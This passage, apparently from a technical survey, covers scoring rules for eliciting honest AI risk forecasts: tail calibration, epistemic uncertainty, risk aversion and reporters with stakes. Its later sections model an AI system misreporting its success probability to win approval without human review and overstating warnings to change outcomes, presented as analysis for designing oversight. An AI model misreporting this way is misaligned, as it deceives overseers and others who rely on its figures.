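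Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, examine whether a collection of proper scores could succeed where each score alone fails. Suppose that when the true distribution is F, a collection penalizes every report with a heavier tail by at least a fixed amount. They prove that the collection must then put no limit on the penalty for reporting F when the true distribution has any heavier tail. Such a collection could separate right tails from wrong ones, but would be of little use for ranking imperfect forecasts.

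### Extreme questions that remain elicitable

Even a statistic about very extreme harms can be elicited if people fix the threshold or probability level in advance. For example, the Brier score elicits the probability of a harm above a trillion dollars, and the pinball loss elicits the 99.9999% quantile. The table shows how several statistics change when the four-outcome belief gains a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 100,000.

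| Statistic | Original belief | With the added chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 99% quantile | 100 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 550 | 560 |
| Probability of a harm above 10,000 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Any probability added to an outcome worse than the current worst case, however small, makes the worst case jump, while a quantile at a fixed level can jump only if the added probability is large enough to push the cumulative probability across that level.

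When the report concerns a fixed threshold, larger stakes and more outcomes can overcome the weak incentives and slow feedback described earlier. They cannot do so for the worst case, because misreporting it can lower the expected score by an arbitrarily small amount. For any given stakes and number of outcomes, some beliefs with very different worst cases have expected scores too close to tell apart.

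Brehmer and Strokorb note that people often want a tail index only to estimate a high quantile or an expected shortfall. People who want those quantities can ask for them directly.

The tail index can also be scored if many outcomes are available and the tail follows a power law. In *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) divide each of the largest outcomes in a sample by the largest outcome outside that group. As the sample grows, these ratios approach a distribution that depends only on the tail index, so a proper score applied to them can rank competing claims about the index. The cut-off for the group has to rise with the sample size, because a fixed cut-off always tests the same part of the distribution. The method avoids the impossibility result by scoring many outcomes together and assuming a regular tail, but no sample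 size is enough for every belief. In the earlier mixture of two tails, for example, a trillion deployments would produce only about two harms in the range where the heavier tail dominates.

Heavy tails also make ordinary comparisons of forecasts less reliable. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) examines two forecasting methods whose score differences have a finite mean but apparently infinite variance. In simulations of that situation, the standard test for equal accuracy too often finds a difference where none exists, even with 5,000 or more observations.

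### The forecaster's dilemma

Most cases reveal little about the tail, but judging forecasters only on the cases in which disaster struck makes always predicting disaster a worthwhile strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this general problem with the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people in 2009. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

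In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, with an overall standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knows the predictable part and reports the correct distribution. An "extremist" has the same information but shifts every forecast up by 2.5. Over all the outcomes, the correct forecasts have an average CRPS of 0.46 (lower is better), against 2.05 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scores better, at 0.79 against 0.96. This reversal occurs when outcomes are hard to predict, but when the noise is small, the correct forecasts score better on the largest outcomes too.

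If an evaluator scores only some outcomes, the system's best report is its belief conditional on one of those outcomes occurring. Suppose an evaluator of the four-outcome system ignores every deployment with a harm below 100. The system then does best to report a 75% chance of a harm of 100 and a 25% chance of 1,000, although it believes there is a 90% chance of no harm. Under squared error, its best single-figure report is 325 instead of 7.3.

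Choosing cases by their outcome biases an evaluation even if nobody exaggerates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that when people review a forecast because something extreme happened, even a well-calibrated forecast looks too low. A review of an AI system's risk forecasts would have the same bias if it covered only the deployments that went wrong. Lerch and colleagues point out that grouping cases by the forecast avoids this bias. For example, an evaluator can examine every deployment to which the system gave a risk above 1%, whether or not harm followed.

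### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

A valid way to emphasize disasters is to score every case but count only the high thresholds. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by leaving out every threshold below some fixed level $t$:

$$\int_t^\infty\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

When a deployment causes no harm, this score still penalizes a system that gave disaster a high probability. With $t=100$, the truthful four-outcome report has an expected penalty of 4.5, against 58.5 for the exaggerated report of 75% and 25%. If the evaluator applies the ordinary CRPS only to harms of 100 or more, the exaggerated report has the lower penalty, 169 against 317. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted score also puts the correct forecasts back ahead of the extremist's, with 0.018 against 0.575.

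This score is proper but not strictly proper, because it doesn't depend on how the system distributes probability below $t$. Adding the ordinary CRPS makes it strictly proper.

However, weighting doesn't create information about the tail. Lerch and colleagues compared a normal distribution with a heavier-tailed alternative, using samples with about five expected observations in the tail region. For extreme thresholds, tests based on the ordinary log score detected the difference much better than tests based on weighted scores. This is because, when one of the two distributions is the true one, no test of the same size is more powerful than a comparison of their likelihoods, and a test based on the log score makes nearly the same comparison.

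The choice of score has affected conclusions about AI weather models. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to win when only observed records counted, while the AI models generally won under threshold-weighted scores. The AI models predicted records too rarely and mostly lost points for misses, while the physics-based model lost them mainly for false alarms. Even a valid score involves a choice about how heavily to penalize each error. The threshold-weighted squared error in the study penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides.

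### Checking calibration in the tail

Evaluators can also check directly whether extreme forecasts match outcomes. Allen and colleagues propose checking how often outcomes exceed a high threshold and how severe those outcomes are.

To check occurrence, the evaluator divides the number of outcomes above the threshold by the sum of the forecast probabilities. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts understated the risk. To check severity, the evaluator finds the position of each outcome above the threshold within the forecast's distribution of outcomes above the threshold. These positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a cluster near 1 means the forecast tails are too light. Both checks are necessary because a forecast can describe the severity of disasters perfectly and still assign them a hundredth of their true probability.

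The occurrence ratio can hide errors that cancel out. If half the deployments have a 2% risk and half have none, a system that reports 1% every time predicts the right total. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) therefore recommends comparing frequencies with forecasts at each level of reported probability, using all the cases. The system that always reports 1% passes this check too, so the check doesn't reward knowing which deployments are risky and has to accompany a proper score.

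Checks of tail calibration can detect problems that the score misses. Allen and colleagues compared two ways of statistically correcting 81,548 rain forecasts for central Europe. Forecasts based on a logistic distribution had a CRPS about 1% better than those based on a distribution from extreme value theory, but their tails were much too light. The forecasts based on extreme value theory were far better calibrated for heavy rain.

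Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found the same weakness in training. They trained a neural network 100 times to forecast UK wind speeds, changing only the random elements of training. All 100 versions had similar CRPS and good overall calibration, but some were reasonably calibrated for strong winds and others were severely miscalibrated. Adding a threshold-weighted CRPS to the training loss reduced average tail miscalibration by 49% and worsened the ordinary CRPS by only 0.11%. For a simpler model, a direct penalty on tail miscalibration reduced it by 65%, but worsened the CRPS by almost 5% and nearly tripled overall miscalibration.

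Researchers have begun to apply such checks to other AI forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) uses them for record heat and notes that intervals with good overall coverage may be untrustworthy for extremes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests general-purpose AI models for time series and finds that overconfident models tend to be even more overconfident in the tails. But its tails begin at the 10% and 90% quantiles, and it leaves the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles to future work. Wessel and colleagues set their threshold at a wind speed that about 2.5% of observations exceed, because they had too little data for a higher one.

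## How sure the system is of its own estimate

A system that puts the chance of failure at 1% may be sure or unsure of the underlying failure rate. Suppose one system is certain that deployments fail 1% of the time. Another gives a 10% chance that the failure rate is 10% and a 90% chance that it is zero. Both report 1% for a single deployment, and both expect an average of one failure over 100 deployments. But the certain system puts the chance of at least one failure in those 100 at 63%, while the unsure system puts it at 10%, because it predicts either no failures or about ten.

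How sure the system is of its estimate doesn't matter for a single decision that cannot wait. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* notes that even models with second-order beliefs usually average them into one distribution when making a decision.

How sure the system is matters a great deal when people can test first. After 30 test runs without a failure, the unsure system should cut its estimate from 1% to about 0.05%. A single failure should instead raise that estimate from 1% to 10%. The certain system should stay at 1% in both cases.

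Machine-learning researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which here is a lack of knowledge about the failure rate. If we count a failure as 1 and a success as 0, the variance of a single outcome is 0.0099 for both systems. All of that variance is aleatoric for the certain system, while for the unsure system 0.0090 is aleatoric and 0.0009 is epistemic.

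### One trial reveals only the average

Let $\theta$ be the failure rate. If the penalty depends on a report $r$ and on whether one deployment fails, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta]\,S(r,1)+(1-\mathbb{E}[\theta])\,S(r,0).$$

A system's expected penalty depends on its belief about $\theta$ only through the average of that belief, which is 1% for both systems. They therefore have the same expected penalty for every possible report, and no score can give them different best answers. Raising the stakes or rewording the question doesn't change this.

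Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) prove the general result in *Elicitability*, as part of the theory of the unmonitored analyst mentioned earlier. Any belief about an unknown rate implies a forecast distribution for whatever the evaluator will observe. Payments tied to that observation can elicit exactly what the forecast distribution determines. In their main example, a regulator who tests a drug on one random patient can give the manufacturer an incentive to reveal its average estimate of how often the drug works, but not how sure it is of that estimate.

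An evaluator can learn more from other kinds of observation. Suppose tanks are numbered from 1 upwards and the evaluator sees the number on one tank chosen at random. That number is enough to elicit the system's complete belief about how many tanks there are, because each possible belief implies a different forecast for the number.

If yearly failures follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, a system's forecast of one year's count can reveal its whole belief about the failure rate. A system certain that the rate is one failure a year forecasts a count with a variance of 1. A system that gives a 10% chance to a rate of ten a year and a 90% chance to a rate of zero forecasts a variance of 10. But a system that knows the rate and expects failures to come in clusters would also forecast a high variance, so this method depends on the Poisson model being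 right.

A designer can correct for some errors in the records. Suppose a record shows the true result 90% of the time and a coin flip otherwise. A true failure rate of 1% then becomes a recorded rate of 5.9%, and a designer who knows the error rate can convert between the two. Azrieli and colleagues show that such noise leaves the set of elicitable statistics unchanged, though the payments may have to cover a wider range. However, a record that is wrong exactly half the time gives no information about the true result.

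### Two or more trials

*Multi-Observation Elicitation*, a 2017 paper, studies losses that compare one report with several independent observations.

Extra observations can reduce how many numbers a forecaster must report. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) calls the workable combinations of reported numbers and observations the "elicitation frontier".

For the failure rate, two trials are already a large improvement. If the trials share one rate and are otherwise independent, the chance that both fail is the average of $\theta^2$. This is 0.0001 for the certain system and 0.001 for the unsure one. The variance of the rate follows from two probabilities that a proper score can elicit:

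$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta)=\Pr(\text{both fail})-\Pr(\text{one given trial fails})^2.$$

The variance is 0 for the certain system and 0.0009 for the unsure system, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Two trials can therefore show whether a system is completely certain of the rate.

With $n$ trials, an evaluator can elicit the averages of $\theta$, $\theta^2$ and so on up to $\theta^n$. But if the rate could be any number from 0 to 1, no finite number of pass-or-fail trials can elicit the belief's median or mode. The third belief in this table shows the problem for two trials.

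| Belief about the failure rate | One trial fails | Both of two fail | All of three fail | At least one of 100 fails | Median and mode of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 63% | 1% |
| 10% with probability 1/10, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10% | 0 |
| 16% with probability 1/26, otherwise 0.4% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00016 | 36% | 0.4% |

The last two beliefs give the same forecast for two trials, so no score based on two trials can distinguish them. A third trial does, but other pairs of beliefs give the same forecast for three trials and still have different medians. The table also shows that the mean and variance of the rate don't determine the risk over many deployments, which is 10% under one belief and 36% under the other.

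For the mode, Azrieli and colleagues start with a belief that spreads probability equally over many possible rates. If there are enough rates, some small shift of probability among them leaves the forecast for the trials unchanged. That shift and its opposite make different rates the most probable, so two beliefs can have different modes but give the same forecast.

However, if only $n$ rates are possible, $n-1$ trials are always enough to elicit the whole belief. For example, two trials are enough if everyone knows that the rate is 0, 1% or 10%. And if the belief is a reasonably smooth density, $n$ trials give an approximation whose squared error shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$.

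The incentive can still be very weak. Under the log score for two trials, the unsure system adds 0.0015 to its expected penalty by giving the certain system's forecast instead of its own. Over fifty pairs scored separately, the added penalty totals 0.07. If 100 deployments share a rate and are scored on one joint forecast, the added penalty is 2.0, about 27 times as much for the same number of deployments. Evaluators who want to know how sure a system is should therefore score long runs together where they can.

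### Networks that report their own uncertainty

Many developers have tried to train networks to output second-order beliefs from data with one outcome per case. In evidential deep learning, the network's output describes a distribution over possible probabilities, and training reduces a loss on the observed outcomes.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude that no loss seems to reward honest reports of second-order beliefs the way proper scores reward honest reports of ordinary probabilities. For strict incentives, this follows from the single-trial argument, because two second-order beliefs with the same average give every report the same expected loss.

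Their theorems also rule out, under either of two conditions, any loss that makes the truth even one of several best reports. That seems too strong. The first condition is that the loss changes continuously and is lower exactly when the report gives the actual outcome a higher average probability. With two possible outcomes, the Brier score of the reported average meets this condition, yet an honest report is always among the best. The conclusion that matters for training still holds, because this score ignores the spread and so gives no reason to report it correctly.

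The details depend on how the loss treats the reported distribution. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, divide the methods into two families. One family averages the reported probabilities and then applies an ordinary loss, which leaves the spread undetermined. The other applies the loss to each possible probability and then averages. With squared error, this gives

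$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[(\theta-y)^2\big]=(m-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}_Q(\theta),$$

where $Q$ is the reported distribution and $m$ is its mean. Any reported spread raises the penalty, so the best report always claims complete certainty.

Developers therefore often add a term that rewards spread. A common choice is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the report and an even spread over all probabilities. If the report can take any shape, the best one is then

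$$Q(\theta)\propto e^{-(\theta-p)^2/\lambda},\qquad 0\le\theta\le 1,$$

where $p$ is the system's average belief. This is a bell curve around $p$, cut off at 0 and 1, and its width depends on the developer's choice of $\lambda$. The certain and unsure systems would give identical reports. Setting $\lambda=0.0018$ gives the uncut curve the unsure system's standard deviation of 3 percentage points, but cutting it off at zero raises the reported average from 1% to about 2.8%.

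Jürgens and colleagues find that evidential methods for classification, numerical prediction and counts all fail to represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The reported uncertainty can still help rank cases, for example to flag unfamiliar inputs. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) similarly concludes that the methods can do well on practical tasks despite quantifying uncertainty poorly. Neither result justifies reading a reported spread of 3 percentage points literally.

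A common alternative is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, but networks that share a bias can agree on a wrong answer. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that widely used methods ignore such bias, and so overstate the randomness of outcomes and understate the model's lack of knowledge. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that there is still no broadly accepted way to evaluate second-order predictions.

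*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) also uses single outcomes. It defines a model as epistemically calibrated if, among all cases with the same reported distribution, the outcome occurs as often as that distribution's mean implies. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because it separately checks cases with the same mean but different spreads. However, it checks only the mean within each group, so a system that knows the failure rate is 1% would pass if it always reported the unsure system's belief. Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives, which fits the limit on what single outcomes can reveal.

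### Training on pairs of outcomes

Several outcomes per case can separate a system's uncertainty about its own estimate from real ambiguity in the case, which a better loss function cannot do with only one outcome per case. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that looks at X-rays and gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The scans may be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which. If one doctor labels each scan, the labels split evenly either way. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones.

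Epistemic uncertainty here means the variation in true rates among cases that the model treats alike, which evaluators can check. Ahdritz and colleagues show that $k$ independent labels per case are enough to check the average of the rate and of each of its powers up to the $k$th, and that the remaining error in the whole distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train models on pairs of answers with the ordinary log score. The model predicts the first answer, then sees it and predicts the second. A model that already knows the distribution of answers gains nothing from seeing one, so any change in its prediction measures what it didn't know. For a given answer, the variance is

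$$\Pr(\text{first})\times\big[\Pr(\text{second}\mid\text{first})-\Pr(\text{first})\big].$$

The unsure system raises its estimate from 1% to 10% after seeing a failure, so its variance is $0.01\times(0.10-0.01)=0.0009$, as before. The certain system stays at 1%, so its variance is zero. One can prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when its mean and variance are calibrated in this second-order sense.

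In one experiment, models had to predict how people's labels for each of 10,000 small images would divide. More than 50 people had labeled each image, so the researchers could compare each model's predicted variance with its actual squared error.

| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
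| Eight networks combined | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The harder task had extra classes and scrambled the middle of each image. The combined networks had nearly three times as much error on it, but their disagreement didn't increase. Training on pairs didn't reduce accuracy on the original images, where the best pair model and the combined networks were both correct 94.9% of the time.

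A second experiment used a small language model that made statements about digits of pi. The method filtered out false statements better than the alternatives tested, although the model was sometimes badly miscalibrated on malformed answers. In a third experiment, a model learned routes across a frozen lake from experts who knew which patch was unsafe. The model could see that patch only half the time, but both demonstrations in each pair had the same unsafe patch. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected routes across the lake and kept those that were always safe.

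None of these tests involved forecasts of rare disasters. The guarantees are also loose for small risks. In cases like the unsure system's, Johnson and colleagues can guarantee that the true rate is within about 13 percentage points of 1% at least 95% of the time, a range too wide to rule out a rate of 10%.

### What counts as a repeat

The method requires two outcomes that share the same unknown rate and are otherwise independent. If the same power cut would make both deployments fail, the system that is certain of the 1% rate might give a 1% chance that both fail. The formula would then give a variance of 0.0099, when the correct value is zero. If developers fix the fault after the first failure, so that both can never fail, the formula gives −0.0001, which is impossible for a variance. In both cases a proper score still elicits an honest joint forecast, but the forecast no longer measures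 uncertainty about the rate.

*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends training on pairs to numerical outcomes and notes that the method fails when the answers are perfectly correlated. For example, running a deterministic test twice gives the same result, so the second run adds no information.

Anyone measuring the system's uncertainty with repeated deployments must also decide what stays fixed between them. Suppose one in ten versions of a model has a flaw that makes it fail in 10% of deployments, the other versions never fail, and the forecasting system can't tell which versions have the flaw. Two deployments both fail with probability 0.001 if they use the same version, and 0.0001 if their versions are picked independently. The measured uncertainty is 0.0009 in the first case and zero in the second, although the system's beliefs are the same. A question about confidence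 in a failure rate therefore has to specify whether it means the rate of a single version or the average across versions.

The repeated cases used to test how sure a system is of its estimate can differ from one another. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) scores joint predictions across many different inputs. Some popular methods predicted single outcomes accurately but did poorly on joint predictions, and performance on later decisions depended on the quality of the joint predictions. In the related framework of *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), the outcomes depend on a shared environment that the model has only partial information about. An evaluator could likewise ask a system for a joint forecast of failures across different tasks that might all expose the same hidden flaw.

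If a disaster would end all further deployments, nobody can observe whether a second failure would follow the first. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for health outcomes that occur only once per patient, and call it inherent to the task. The certain and unsure systems still differ about long runs of success, which people can observe. The certain system gives a 37% chance that 100 deployments all succeed, and the unsure system gives 90%. A score for the whole run can therefore distinguish the two systems even if the first failure ends it, but no score can do so with only one deployment.

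Evaluators can also use simulated deployments or smaller failures as repeats. These reveal how sure the system is about the rate of simulated or smaller failures. The system has a separate belief about how well that rate predicts a catastrophe, and scoring it on these repeats gives it no incentive to report that belief truthfully.

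## When the reporter cares about more than its expected score

All the incentives described so far assume that the reporter wants only to minimize its expected penalty. Whether trained language models behave that way is an empirical question, but even a rational reporter might not. It may dislike risk, gain or lose from the event itself, want a particular decision to be made, or change the event by reporting on it. Any of these can make a false report its best option, even under a strictly proper score.

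### Risk aversion

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who reports a probability $r$ that a project will succeed and earns $100[1-(r-y)^2]$, where $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score rescaled so that higher is better. An analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 and reports it earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 earns 75 either way, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough prefers reporting 0.5 to reporting 0.75.

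Risk aversion pulls reports towards one half, where both outcomes pay the same, so a risk-averse reporter overstates rare risks. Suppose the reporter values an amount of money $z$ at $-e^{-\theta z}$, a standard model called exponential utility, where a larger $\theta$ means more risk aversion. With $\theta=1$ and a Brier penalty of at most 1, a reporter that believes a disaster has probability 0.005 does best to report about 0.013. A risk-seeking reporter with the same belief, which values $z$ at $e^{z}$, does best to report about 0.0019. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* credits Winkler and Murphy with describing this pattern in 1970.

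If the designer knows $\theta$, a change to the penalty removes the distortion. A reporter with exponential utility minimizes the average of $e^{\theta\times\text{penalty}}$. The designer can therefore take a strictly proper penalty $S$ that is never negative and charge

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1+\theta S)$$

instead. The reporter then minimizes the average of $1+\theta S$, which is lowest at the truth. Liu and Saona prove that every proper rule for such a reporter comes from an ordinary proper rule through a logarithm of this kind. In their example, an analyst with $\theta=0.03$ prefers the certain 75 to the truthful report. After the correction, the truthful report pays 94.3 or 67.0 and the report of 0.5 pays 81.3. The gap between the truthful payments is now small enough that the analyst prefers the truth.

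The correction itself distorts reports if the designer gets $\theta$ wrong. Under the same corrected rule, an analyst with no dislike of risk would report 0.91 instead of 0.75. If the analyst's belief were 0.005, the best report would be about 0.0013. So a designer who overestimates a system's risk aversion can give it a reason to report only about a quarter of the probability it assigns to a rare disaster.

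Liu and Saona prove that a rule that works for every degree of risk aversion reveals almost nothing. An extremely risk-averse reporter looks only at the worst payment a report could bring, so every report short of complete certainty must have the same worst payment. If two reports have their worst payment in the same outcome, they must also pay the same in the other outcome, since otherwise one of them would always be preferable. This leaves at most two different pairs of payments. Apart from rules that ignore the report, the only option is to pay one fixed amount if the outcome the reporter called likelier occurs, and a lower fixed amount if it doesn't. Reports of 0.0001 and 0.4 then earn the same, so the rule is useless for measuring the risk of a disaster.

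#### Payment in lottery tickets

The evaluator can avoid this problem by offering a chance of winning a fixed prize. After the outcome, the evaluator draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the number exceeds the Brier penalty. An analyst with a belief of 0.75 wins with probability 81.25% by reporting it and 75% by reporting 0.5. Since the only possible results are winning and losing, anyone who prefers winning wants the highest chance of it, however much they dislike risk. Liu and Saona credit Lambert with the general result that random payment of fixed prizes can elicit exact probabilities from reporters with a wide range of attitudes to risk.

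The same trick works for any penalty with an upper limit, including when the range of harms is capped. For an AI system, the reward is then always 0 or 1. But the trick adds noise to feedback that is already noisy, and it doesn't strengthen the weak incentives for rare events.

### A stake in the event

A reporter may also gain or lose from the disaster itself. If an extra unit of reward is always worth the same to it, and its report can't affect the disaster, this stake doesn't matter, because it adds the same amount to the expected value of every report. The stake matters if it makes reward more valuable in one outcome than in the other. Suppose a small extra reward is worth $a$ to the reporter if the disaster happens and $b$ if it doesn't. The reporter then weights the two possible penalties by $pa$ and $(1-p)b$, so under a strictly proper score with small payments its best report is

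$$r=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

If a reporter believes the probability of a disaster is 0.005, its best report is about 0.0025 when reward is worth half as much after the disaster, and about 0.015 when it is worth three times as much. The second case fits a risk-averse reporter that would lose heavily in the disaster. A high report acts as insurance, because it reduces the penalty when the reporter is badly off. A reporter that could collect no reward after the disaster would do best to report zero.

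Smaller payments don't help, because the formula depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $b$. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that the curvature of a person's utility hardly matters when payoffs are small. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that small payoffs are not enough, because the person's other wealth must also be independent of the event. Their companion paper, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, finds that lottery tickets elicit the truth from people with no stake in the event, while scoring rules do so only as the payments approach zero. Both methods can fail if people have a stake and their utility is not linear in money.

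The evaluator also can't detect the problem from the report. A report of 0.0025 could come from a belief of 0.0025 and no stake, or from a belief of 0.005 and a reward worth half as much after a disaster. In *Probabilities and Beliefs* (1996), Karni argues that this ambiguity affects every definition of probability based on choices. Such definitions assume by convention that the value of a payoff doesn't depend on which event occurs, so the probabilities they yield may not match the person's beliefs. Karni and Safra state their conclusion in the title of *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996).

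Later work solved these problems under extra assumptions. Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, propose two kinds of procedure for people with unknown stakes. One infers the stakes from earlier choices. The other assumes that utility is bounded, so the difference in utility between a huge gain and a huge loss is about the same whatever the person already owns. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, gives an experimental design for people whose preferences depend directly on the event. Huge gains and losses are impractical for most reporters, so choosing a reporter without a stake is usually easier.

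### Reports that decide approval

An AI system that asks for permission to act has a stake in the answer. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who care about the decision their forecast triggers, and cancels that interest by adding a compensation term to the score. For example, if approval is worth 10 to the expert whatever happens next, subtracting 10 from the score for each approval makes the expert's true belief the best report again.

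*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers an overseer who can't make such a charge, perhaps because training has already fixed the system's rewards. The system wants to act without human review and reports the probability that its action will succeed. It faces a penalty for inaccuracy, here the Brier score, and gains a fixed amount if the overseer approves.

Suppose a success is worth 1 to the overseer, a failure is worth -9 and a refusal is worth 0. Approval is then worthwhile for the overseer only if the probability of success is at least 0.90. Suppose the system values approval at 0.0025 in units of the Brier score, and the overseer approves every report of 0.90 or more. A system that believes the probability is 0.86 can report 0.90 instead. This worsens its expected Brier score by $0.04^2=0.0016$, but it gains 0.0025 from approval. The overseer loses 0.40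 on average by approving.

The overseer should instead set the bar at the report $r_0$ where a system exactly at the break-even point gains nothing by exaggerating:

$$(r_0-0.90)^2=0.0025,\qquad r_0=0.95.$$

| Believed probability of success | Expected cost of claiming 0.95 | Best report | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.0081 | 0.86 | No |
| 0.89 | 0.0036 | 0.89 | No |
| 0.91 | 0.0016 | 0.95 | Yes |
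| 0.94 | 0.0001 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.0004 | 0.97 | Yes |

Every decision is now right, but some reports are false. For example, a system that believes it has a 9% chance of failure reports 5%. This doesn't hurt an overseer who uses the report only for approval, but Lovén and Tarkoma warn that it harms anyone else who relies on the number, such as a clinician or an insurer setting a premium. They also prove that the misreporting is unavoidable here, because whenever perfect decisions are possible, the overseer's best approval rule gives some systems a reason to exaggerate. A gradual rule has the same effect. In the example, the chance of approval can rise steadily from zero at 0.925 to one at 0.95 without causing any wrong decisions, but a slower rise causes some.

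These results require the overseer to know how much the system values approval relative to accuracy, though not which beliefs are common among systems, and to commit to the rule in advance. The model covers a single interaction in which the action can only succeed or fail. It also scores refused requests, so somebody has to observe an outcome for those, perhaps because a person carries out the action under review.

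Approval must not be worth too much either. A system at the break-even point of 0.90 lowers its expected score by $(1-0.90)^2=0.01$ if it claims certainty, so if approval is worth more than 0.01, no bar is high enough to keep out every system below 0.90. The overseer can instead approve a random fraction of the claims of certainty. If approval is worth 0.02, approving half of them keeps out every system below 0.90, but it also turns away half of the good requests.

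This limit is severe for catastrophic risks. If approval is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below 1 in 1,000, the system must value approval at no more than a millionth of the largest Brier penalty. The log score has no such limit, because its penalty is unbounded. But if approval is worth 0.01 in units of the log score, the bar for approval must be set at a reported risk of about 1 in 60 million. Systems that believe the risk is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 100,000 would both report that figure, so the report would show only that the system believes the risk is below 1 in 1,000.

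### Warnings that change the risk

In the approval model, the report affects permission to act but not the action's chance of success. A risk warning can change the probability of the harm it warns about, because people may take precautions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe this influence with a function $f$, where $f(r)$ is what the system believes the probability will be if it reports $r$. They count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, $r=f(r)$, meaning that the system still believes the report after accounting for how people will react to it.

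Suppose the risk is 10% if the system reports no risk, and each percentage point in its report leads to precautions that cut the risk by half a point, so $f(r)=0.10-0.5r$ until the risk reaches zero. The honest report is 6.7%. The expected Brier penalty has the same form as before, with $f(r)$ in place of a fixed belief:

$$\big(r-f(r)\big)^2+f(r)\big(1-f(r)\big).$$

The system can now lower the second term, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, by frightening people into taking more precautions. Its expected penalty is lowest when it reports 17.5%, which brings the actual risk down to 1.25%. That penalty is 0.039, compared with 0.062 for the honest report.

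When the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1 and $f$ is smooth there, setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero gives

$$r-f(r)=f'(r)\left(r-\tfrac12\right).$$

The error grows with the report's influence and with its distance from even odds, so it can be large for rare disasters. If a warning reduces a small risk, the system overstates the risk. If a warning increases the risk, for example by causing a panic, the system understates it. With $f(r)=0.05+0.5r$, the honest report is 10%, but the best report is zero, which makes the risk 5%.

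For $n$ outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under this score the distance between the best report and the probabilities it leads to is at most $L\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, where the probabilities move by at most $L$ for each unit the report moves. If $L$ is below 1, there is only one honest report, and the best report is within $\frac{L}{1-L}\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ of it. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influences, the average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

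Switching to another proper score doesn't solve the problem in general. Under mild conditions, the best report is almost never honest for any smooth, strictly proper score. As with the added penalties for mean and variance, a small enough misreport helps the reporter's other aims more than it lowers its expected score.

#### Two outcomes and more than two

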